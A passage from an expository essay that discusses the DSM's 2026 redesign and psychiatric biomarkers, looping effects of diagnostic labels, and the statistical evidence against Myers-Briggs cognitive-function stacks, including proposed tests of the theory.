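The committee published its plans in January 2026. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, one or more diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. A clinician who knew little about a patient could record a broad diagnosis such as psychosis instead of guessing at a narrower one. The manual would be online and regularly updated, though KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*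 (2026) reports that the association has set no strict timeline. The committee accepts that its categories are not natural kinds, meaning divisions that exist whether or not anybody uses them, but keeps them because clinicians have to choose between a limited number of treatments.

Most of the biological part is still empty. One candidate is a polygenic risk score, which adds up the effects of thousands of genetic variants. Psychiatry at the Margins reports that people in the top tenth of scores for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of a diagnosis. If the usual risk is 1 per cent, theirs is a little under 2.3 per cent, so nearly 98 in 100 will never have the disorder. A doctor can learn considerably more about a person's risk from knowing that a brother or sister has schizophrenia.

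Another candidate is C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that a cheap blood test can detect. About 27 per cent of patients with depression have raised levels, and they seem to respond better to some other antidepressants than to the usual first choice. The test would miss the other 73 per cent if it were used to diagnose depression, but if depression is several conditions, a test for one of them should miss patients who have the others. Judging every new test by how well it reproduces the existing diagnosis would rule out any test that could improve on that diagnosis.

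*DSM Issues* (2014) recommends adding biological tests to the manual gradually and comparing them with the existing criteria on reliability and validity. A fair comparison needs a standard independent of both, such as which patients get better on which drug, but psychiatrists have too little of this evidence. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), published in September, sets out a plan for collecting it. Kuntz (2026), in *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials*, summarises their view that researchers have found plenty of promising signals but lack shared definitions and independent checks. *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry* (2026) suggests that, for now, biomarkers are more useful for predicting how an illness will develop than for diagnosing it.

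### Labels that change people

Unlike the air whose expansion Regnault measured, people may change when they learn how somebody has classified them. If they do, experts have to revise what they believe about people with that label. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect.

Hacking's main example was multiple personality. Around 1970, when a few sensational cases attracted attention, a patient typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17. Hacking thought the diagnosis had given unhappy people a new way to be unhappy, which therapists and patients then developed together. He did not think the patients were pretending or that their suffering was unreal.

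A label could also change someone who would otherwise have recovered or moved on. Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, argue that thinking in DSM categories can itself change a patient's identity. They argue from experience, one as someone who has received care under such a system and the other as a psychiatrist, and don't show how often this happens. The effects aren't always bad. Hyman points out that someone with a gambling problem may welcome a diagnosis because it can bring treatment and reduce blame.

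Looping makes behavioural evidence harder to interpret, because people may change their behaviour to fit a label. If Karl hears that he is an abstainer, he may refuse the next slice to avoid surprising people, and his colleague will count that as another success for her theory. The second walker would be especially easy to mislead this way, because someone who answers questions by consulting their reputation will presumably consult what the psychologist has just told them about themselves.

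An experimenter can test whether a label causes the behaviour it predicts by assessing two hundred people and telling a randomly chosen half their results. If the label predicts behaviour equally well in both halves, it probably reflected something that was already there. If it predicts well only among the people who heard it, hearing the label is causing the behaviour.

### When a placeholder has hardened

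People can use a placeholder for a long time without mistaking it for the real process. Engineers, for example, still use colour-matching curves without mistaking them for cones. Asking users whether they think the label is provisional isn't a sufficient test either, because Hyman's researchers would have said yes and still made the mistake.

It is better to look at what researchers do. The clearest sign of the mistake is that they stop collecting information that could count against the category, as the genetic studies did when they recorded only what they needed for a diagnosis. Another is that they blame the new measure whenever it disagrees with the category. Karl's colleagues make the same mistake with the label "abstainer" if he eats a slice and they all decide that he can't be feeling well, or if none of them can name a result that would make them drop the label.

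Rules can make a provisional category hard to change even when nobody believes it describes a real process. The DSM is hard to change because insurers, courts, schools and drug regulators all use its categories, and because a new definition of a disorder can make years of earlier research difficult to compare with later work. Clinicians and researchers can limit the damage by recording symptoms as well as the diagnosis, so that the same patients can be reclassified if the boundaries move.

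By these standards, the DSM had become badly rigid by the time Hyman left NIMH. The 2026 plans would make it somewhat less rigid by allowing for biological evidence and for symptoms that cross the old boundaries. Psychiatry at the Margins recommends that the manual go further and state the evidence, if any, for each of its thresholds. Clinicians could then at least see which thresholds came from studies and which came from a committee's judgment about how many symptoms to require.

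## Jung's cognitive functions and the Myers-Briggs types as a test

Psychiatrists settled for crude categories because they had patients to treat and no better system to use. People who defend the Myers-Briggs types often make a similar case. They accept that the questionnaire is crude, but argue that it points to how a person thinks, which rival tests leave out. The LessWrong post about the two walkers takes this view. The theory behind the questionnaire makes definite claims, and researchers have tested some of them.

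### From four letters to an order of functions

Jung described two ways of perceiving, sensing and intuition, and two ways of judging, thinking and feeling. Each can be extraverted (directed at the outside world) or introverted (directed inwards), which makes eight Jungian functions. Sakinorva's *the cognitive functions*, an online history of the theory, quotes the definitions in the official Myers-Briggs manual. In brief, they are:

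| | Extraverted | Introverted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Gathering detailed facts about the present | Storing facts and details |
| Intuition | Scanning for new ideas and possibilities | Drawing insight from unconscious images and patterns |
| Thinking | Imposing logical order on the surroundings | Developing an accurate, orderly system of ideas |
| Feeling | Creating harmony by meeting people's needs | Seeking inner harmony through one's own values |

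Jung based a person's type mainly on which function dominated. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers, who developed their questionnaire in the 1940s, also gave a second function an important role.

The questionnaire gives each person four letters: E or I (extraversion or introversion), S or N (sensing or intuition), T or F (thinking or feeling), and J or P (judging or perceiving). The simplest way to read them is as positions on four separate scales. But many users treat them as a code for an order of functions, often called a stack. Reynierse (2009), in *The Case Against Type Dynamics*, sets out the rules, which work like this for an INTP:

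1. The middle letters name the two preferred functions, here intuition and thinking.
2. The last letter shows which of the two faces outwards. J means the judging function and P the perceiving one, so an INTP has extraverted intuition and introverted thinking.
3. The first letter shows which of them leads. For an I it is the introverted one, so introverted thinking comes first.
4. The third function is the opposite of the second, and the fourth is the opposite of the first. That gives sensing, then feeling.

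Here are three types in the version of the theory that is now most common online:

| Type | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTP | Introverted thinking | Extraverted intuition | Introverted sensing | Extraverted feeling |
| INTJ | Introverted intuition | Extraverted thinking | Introverted feeling | Extraverted sensing |
| ESFJ | Extraverted feeling | Introverted sensing | Extraverted intuition | Introverted thinking |

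An INTP differs from an INTJ on only one of the four scales and from an ESFJ on all four. In the function stacks, however, the INTP and INTJ have no functions in common, while the ESFJ has the INTP's four in reverse order. The two readings therefore make very different predictions about which types are alike. They also differ about people near the middle of the J–P scale, for whom changing a single answer barely moves the score but may change all four functions.

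Eight functions can be ordered in 40,320 ways (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the theory allows 16 of them. If people's orders were random, only one person in 2,520 would have an allowed one. The theory therefore makes a much bolder claim than that people vary along four scales, and it should be easier to refute. In practice the theory is less definite. If it specifies only the first four positions, 1,680 orders are possible, and one person in 105 would fit by chance.

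Supporters also disagree about whether the third function is introverted or extraverted. The version in the table comes from a 1983 book on prayer and Christian values by Harold Grant and two co-authors, who relied on observations of students and people at retreats. According to Sakinorva, they admitted that their model needed further testing. In the official manual, the third function has the opposite orientation, so an INTP would have extraverted sensing. The psychologist Naomi Quenk thinks it can have either orientation.

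Jung may have disagreed about the second function. His long-time assistant C. A. Meier wrote that the first two functions are either both introverted or both extraverted. Inner Explorations' *Tracking the Elusive Human, Vol. 2* describes a man who believed, as did two interviewers, that he led with introverted sensing, supported by thinking. His questionnaire result included the same two functions, but its last letter reversed their order.

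Even the definitions of the functions vary. In the Myers-Briggs manual, introverted sensing stores facts and details, whereas Jung wrote that someone dominated by it moves in "a mythological world" where houses and rivers seem like kindly gods or wicked demons. A test that accurately measured introverted sensing under one definition would probably not do so under the other.

### What the defence gets right

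Another LessWrong post, *What would it mean for the Myers-Briggs personality test to be pseudoscientific?*, asks whether people get the same result twice, whether the parts of each scale correlate, whether people cluster into sixteen groups, and whether knowing someone's type helps predict what they do. A commenter objected that these questions treat the letters as scales, whereas the letters are "a very, very confusing way" to state an order of functions. The commenter knew of no study of the functions themselves.

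This complaint is reasonable, because a questionnaire records people's answers and not how they reached them, as the two walkers showed. A study of the T–F scale therefore can't show whether introverted and extraverted thinking are different processes. But some studies of the types can still test the theory. If the letters encode an order of functions, people with different letters should differ in the ways that order implies.

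The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) defends the types more modestly, without claiming that they describe mental processes. In *On Types of Typologies*, he accepts that Myers and Briggs had no good basis for choosing four divisions, and compares their types to European countries. Conquerors and diplomats drew the borders, often badly, yet knowing that "Andreas is Greek, but Franz is German" helps you guess each man's likely colouring and favourite drink. Latitude and longitude, (38, 24) and (52, 13), would describe them more precisely, but most people would need a map to work out the countries. Similarly, a type condenses a person's answers into something easy to remember and discuss, even if it adds nothing to those answers. Alexander knows about the Forer effect, and says that his own type's description still fits him better than the others do.

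Types can be useful in this way without being natural kinds. But comparing them to countries makes them look better than they are, because countries have different laws, schools and languages, which make people on one side of a border more like each other. Nothing comparable happens to people who score just above the middle of a scale. Alexander's third example, Maria, is at (46, 6), close to Geneva, where France and Switzerland meet. If you knew only her country, you might imagine her as much more like someone in Brittany or Zurich than like her neighbours across the border.

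Most people score near a border of this kind on at least one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, 38 per cent of people are within half a standard deviation of the middle on any one scale. If the four scales are also unrelated, 85 per cent are that close on at least one (1 − 0.62⁴).

### What the four letters measure

The best-known independent study of the official questionnaire is McCrae and Costa's *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989). They compared the results of 267 men and 201 women, aged 19 to 93, with Big Five scores based on the participants' own answers and on ratings by people who knew them. They found that the questionnaire measured four fairly independent dimensions, and they found no support for distinct types. The dimensions overlapped with all of the Big Five traits except neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious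 or upset, so the LessWrong commenter was wrong to say that the MBTI hardly correlates with the Big Five.

McCrae and Costa concluded that either Jung's theory was wrong or the Myers-Briggs questionnaire measured it badly. A defender of the functions can accept the second explanation, but can't then use the questionnaire to decide which functions people have.

In The Psychologist's *In defence of the MBTI* (2015), the psychologist Rowan Bayne argues that evidence for the Big Five generally supports the MBTI too, because the two correlate highly. This is a good defence of the MBTI's four scales, but it doesn't support the cognitive functions, because the Big Five theory explains the evidence without them.

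The scales are also reliable in one sense. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, reviewed 193 studies of the current standard form, with 57,170 participants in all. Internal consistency, which shows how far answers to questions on the same scale agree, was between 0.85 and 0.92. But only 10 of the articles provided evidence on this, whereas 178 reported how many people of each type were in a sample. Researchers have mostly been using the questionnaire rather than testing it. Outside the official manual, Erford and colleagues found no studies that examined the structure of the scales or gave people the test twice. (The Myers & Briggs Foundation, which promotes the test, says that the review missed several retest studies from the early 2000s.)

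Retests matter because a reliable score can produce an unreliable type. Suppose that scores on each scale correlate at 0.9 from one occasion to the next, which would be excellent. If the scores follow a bell curve and the test splits them in the middle, the chance of getting the same letter twice is:

1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π = 0.86

If the four letters are unrelated, the chance of getting the same type is 0.86⁴, or about 54 per cent. If the correlation is 0.8, the chance falls to 40 per cent. People can get a different type without any change in personality, because many of them start close to a dividing line.

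### How well the types predict

Critics of the types often argue that a personality measure should be judged by what it predicts. The LessWrong post with the four tests calls the MBTI pointless to the extent that it can't predict, regardless of how it does on the other tests. That standard is too strict for a measure meant to reveal a process, because someone might discover a real process before finding a use for it. But if a process never helped to predict anything, nobody would have a reason to believe it exists.

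Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024), in *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, compared several kinds of test. They asked 559 paid participants in the United States about roughly 40 outcomes, such as life satisfaction, exercise, income and close friendships. Then they predicted each person's outcomes with formulas fitted to other participants, so that a test couldn't appear more accurate just because it had more scores to fit. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect.

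| Information used | Average accuracy (R) |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores | 0.23 |
| Big Five without neuroticism | 0.18 |
| Four Jungian scores | 0.15 |
| Four Jungian letters | 0.11 |

None of these is very accurate. An R of 0.23 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in an outcome, and 0.11 for about 1 per cent. Star signs predicted nothing, so the letters contain some information, but adding the Jungian results to the Big Five did not improve its predictions.

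The fall from 0.15 to 0.11 is what you would expect if the letters were arbitrary divisions of a continuous scale. Splitting a bell-shaped score in the middle multiplies its correlation with anything else by about 0.8, which would lower 0.15 to 0.12. If people came in two kinds, and scores differed within each kind only through measurement error, the letters should have predicted about as well as the scores. Most people were near the middle of these scales, whereas few are near the middle for handedness, which the Myers-Briggs Company, the official test's publisher, compares its types to.

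The company complained to Ferretti and colleagues that they had written their own questionnaire instead of using the official one. The objection is fair for the exact figures. Among 118 participants who remembered their type from an earlier test, the new questionnaire matched 72 per cent of the letters and 32 per cent of the full types. The objection is weaker for the finding about splitting, which should apply to any test with bell-shaped scores.

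The company also said that its test was never designed to predict life outcomes and that it discourages people from using it to predict performance. Even so, Clearer Thinking's *MBTI-Style Personality Tests* (2025) reports that it is not uncommon for managers to consult types when deciding whom to hire or promote.

The evidence is not encouraging for teams either, though they are a more natural use for the test. *The Influence of Myers-Briggs type Indicator profiles on team development processes* (2009) examined 1,630 people in 156 teams at a Swedish industrial firm. The mix of types in a team did not predict the team's development very well, although the article suggested that the test could help colleagues understand each other.

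The types predict a little, and the scores behind them predict more. None of this shows whether the functions exist. Ferretti and colleagues gave each letter its own weight and added up the results, so they couldn't have detected any effect that depends on how the letters combine.

### Looking for the order in the data

The function theory needs the letters to combine in a particular way. The official test's stated purpose, as University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator®, Form M* quotes it, includes describing types that "result from interactions among the preferences". In Grant's version, TJ and FP types share extraverted thinking and introverted feeling, while TP and FJ types share introverted thinking and extraverted feeling. Suppose the average scores for tidiness are:

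| | J | P |
|---|---|---|
| T | 8 | 4 |
| F | 7 | 3 |

Here J adds four points and T adds one. The scores for TJ and FP add up to 11, and so do those for TP and FJ, so there is no sign that the types who share functions have anything else in common. If the shared functions affected tidiness, one total would usually be larger. Reynierse reports that several teams have looked for interactions between the letters in large sets of ratings, questionnaires and values. The interactions they found were usually small and often explained a trivial share of the variation.

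In research published in 2008, he and John Harker also tested the order directly. Extraverted sensing, for example, comes first for ESTPs and ESFPs, second for ISTPs and ISFPs, third for ENFJs and ENTJs, and fourth for INFJs and INTJs. If a description such as "competitive" reflects this function, it should fit each group less well than the one before. They ran 270 tests of Grant's version of the order and 270 of the official manual's version.

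| Result | Grant's version | Manual's version |
|---|---|---|
| The full predicted order | 0 | 1 |
| First and second equal, and both above third and fourth | 106 | 99 |
| Part of the predicted order | 47 | 45 |
| A reversal, such as second above first | 54 | 50 |

The four scales explain the second row as well as the theory does. The types that have sensing first or second all have an S in their code, and the others all have an N, so a difference between the two groups is a difference between S and N.

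The single success in 540 tests is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the full order required every step to be statistically significant. The reversals are stronger evidence against it, because partial successes did not clearly outnumber them, as they should have if the order were real but hard to detect.

The E–I scale can explain why both are common. The 1998 edition of the official manual reported five significant differences between people who had a function first and people who had it second. Reynierse counts three as supporting the theory and two as contradicting it:

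| Outcome | Higher group | Lower group | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | ESTJ, ENTJ | ISTJ, INTJ | Yes |
| Friendships | ESTJ, ENTJ | ISTJ, INTJ | Yes |
| Social life | ESFJ, ENFJ | ISFJ, INFJ | Yes |
| Accomplishment | ESTJ, ESFJ | ISTJ, ISFJ | No |
| Home and family | ENFJ, ENTJ | INFJ, INTJ | No |

The extraverts scored higher in all five cases. The theory therefore fits the results for extraverted functions, which extraverts have first, but not for introverted functions, which introverts have first. The extraversion scale alone accounts for both the successes and the failures.

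Reynierse overstates his case in places. He calls the reversals "fatal" on the grounds that nothing can both be and not be, but a statistical tendency can have exceptions without contradiction. He also prefers a theory in which each letter simply adds its own effect, and reports that it predicted the right order in every one of almost 500 tests. That record isn't very impressive, because if "competitive" correlates more strongly with T than with E, it is almost bound to fit ET types best, then IT, EF and IF types, at least among similar people.

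A defender can also answer that words like "competitive" describe behaviour rather than thinking, or that the questionnaire assigned people the wrong stacks. Both could be true. The evidence is strong against the claim that a person's four-letter type reveals an order of functions that shows up in ordinary descriptions of people. It does not settle whether introverted and extraverted thinking are different processes.

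### Nardi's brain recordings

Dario Nardi, an author and consultant on personality type, has tried to observe the functions in the brain. His slides for a talk, *Neuroscience and Type* (Nardi, 2018), describe EEG recordings from more than 300 people since 2006. Each person spent about an hour on 20 tasks, such as arithmetic, word play and tossing a ball. Nardi had established their types beforehand, using the MBTI or a similar test followed by a confirmation process. He reports that people of different types tend to have different patterns of brain activity, and shows an ESFP and an INTP as typical examples.

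If this worked, it would be the most direct evidence for the theory so far. But the slides give only examples of the link and no measure of its strength. They report no comparison with people randomly assigned to types, and no step to keep whoever interpreted a recording from knowing the person's type. A talk for a general audience may omit such details, but they matter a great deal here. Comparing each of 16 types with everyone else on 20 tasks means 320 comparisons for every region of the brain. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 16 of them would look like discoveries by chance alone.

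Researchers who look for the Big Five in EEG recordings face the same problem. A 2020 study searched recordings of people at rest and found a meaningful result for agreeableness. *Can personality traits be predicted from resting-state EEG oscillations?* (2024) treated that result as exploratory and tried to replicate it. No independent team appears to have tried to replicate Nardi's patterns. According to Law School Transparency, he also founded and runs Radiance House, which publishes books and training materials on personality. Independent checks are more important because of this business, though it doesn't make him wrong.

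BAPT's *In Conversation With Dario Nardi* (2022) says the EEG work has led to four subtypes of each of the 16 types. The theory now has 64 categories, so a sample of 300 people would average fewer than five per category.

Other researchers, including Bhardwaj, Tomar and colleagues (2023), have tried to predict Myers-Briggs types from EEG. Success would not be enough to show that Jung's functions exist, because a computer might do well just by recognising extraverts.

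However, one of Nardi's claims would make a good test. Auburn (2013), a post on a typology forum, quotes him as saying that he could guess a person's type from their brain activity "quite a bit of the time". He would first check whether the left or the right side at the very front of the brain was more active, which would narrow sixteen types to eight. Auburn links this to whether a judging or a perceiving function comes first. Judging comes first for ESTJ, ENTJ, ESFJ, ENFJ, ISTP, INTP, ISFP and INFP. Each letter appears in half of these types, so no single Myers-Briggs scale could separate them from the other eight.

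Nardi could try to classify 160 unlabelled recordings of people he has never met, ten of each type. By guessing, he would put about 80 in the correct half and name the exact type of about 10. If he put 100 in the correct half, both luck and the four scales would be very poor explanations.

### A test of the functions themselves

The LessWrong commenter who complained that nobody had studied the functions also proposed how to do it, in four steps. Each should begin only if the one before it succeeds. The commenter did not specify what would count as failure, but it is possible to do so:

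| Step | A result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|
| Measure each of the eight functions separately | Signs of introverted thinking go with signs of extraverted thinking as closely as with each other |
| Compare the introverted and extraverted versions of each function | Most people use both about equally, with no sign of two groups |
| Find which orders of functions are common | The permitted orders are no more common than the rest |
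| Follow people for years | Their orders change as much as if they were random |

The first step, identifying which functions people use, is the hardest. The commenter suggests that people can find their type by reading descriptions of the functions and recognising how they usually think, but this relies on introspection and on descriptions that writers on type disagree about. A researcher would do better to start with a task, such as solving puzzles using a standard procedure that stops working halfway through without warning. People who rely on their own system of ideas should presumably notice sooner than those who apply the procedure. If the same people also noticed flaws sooner in quite different tasks, and Big Five and intelligence scores couldn't explain it, introverted thinking would begin to look like a real process.

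For the second step, the commenter expects scores to form two humps, one for people who favour the introverted version of a function and one for people who favour the extraverted version. A single hump would not rule out two groups, because two equally large, bell-shaped groups merge into one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Even if there is only one group, the functions could still exist, but sorting people into types by them would be arbitrary.

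The third step needs only each person's first two functions, not a ranking of all eight. Whichever function comes first, Myers's rules allow only two of the other seven to come second. If someone's first function is introverted thinking, for instance, the second must be extraverted sensing or extraverted intuition. By chance, the rule would hold for 29 per cent of people (2/7). If it held for 70 per cent, that would be impressive support for Myers. If the first two functions were usually both introverted or both extraverted, Meier's reading of Jung would be right and the usual code would be wrong. If neither pattern was common, the sixteen stacks would not be real, though the functions still might be.

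There is currently little reason to believe in eight distinct functions. Nobody seems to have passed the first step, and most of the studies that bear on the later steps went against the theory. This doesn't show that the functions don't exist, because showing that would require measures good enough to detect them.

### Whether the placeholder defence applies

The placeholder argument assumes that behaviour carries some trace of the process behind it. This is easy to accept for the four scales, since something must make people who enjoy parties also enjoy meeting strangers, but it is disputed for the functions. An INTP result reflects introverted thinking only if such a process exists and the J–P scale helps to identify it, and the evidence about J–P is poor.

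The argument also assumes that a crude measure is better than none. But anyone who wants to predict behaviour can use Big Five scores, or at least the Myers-Briggs scores before the test turns them into letters. Someone who wants to know how a person thinks can reasonably object that the Big Five isn't designed to measure that. Even for this purpose, a crude measure can be worse than none, because a manager who is sure that a colleague leads with introverted thinking may never ask him how he reached a decision.

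Regnault knew where his faulty thermometers would do little harm, but nobody knows where the functions would do little harm. A researcher can still use them provisionally, as Feest recommends for operational definitions. A friend can use the types to start a conversation about how two people differ. Neither use justifies telling a person which functions they have, because the code that assigns the functions has failed most of its tests.
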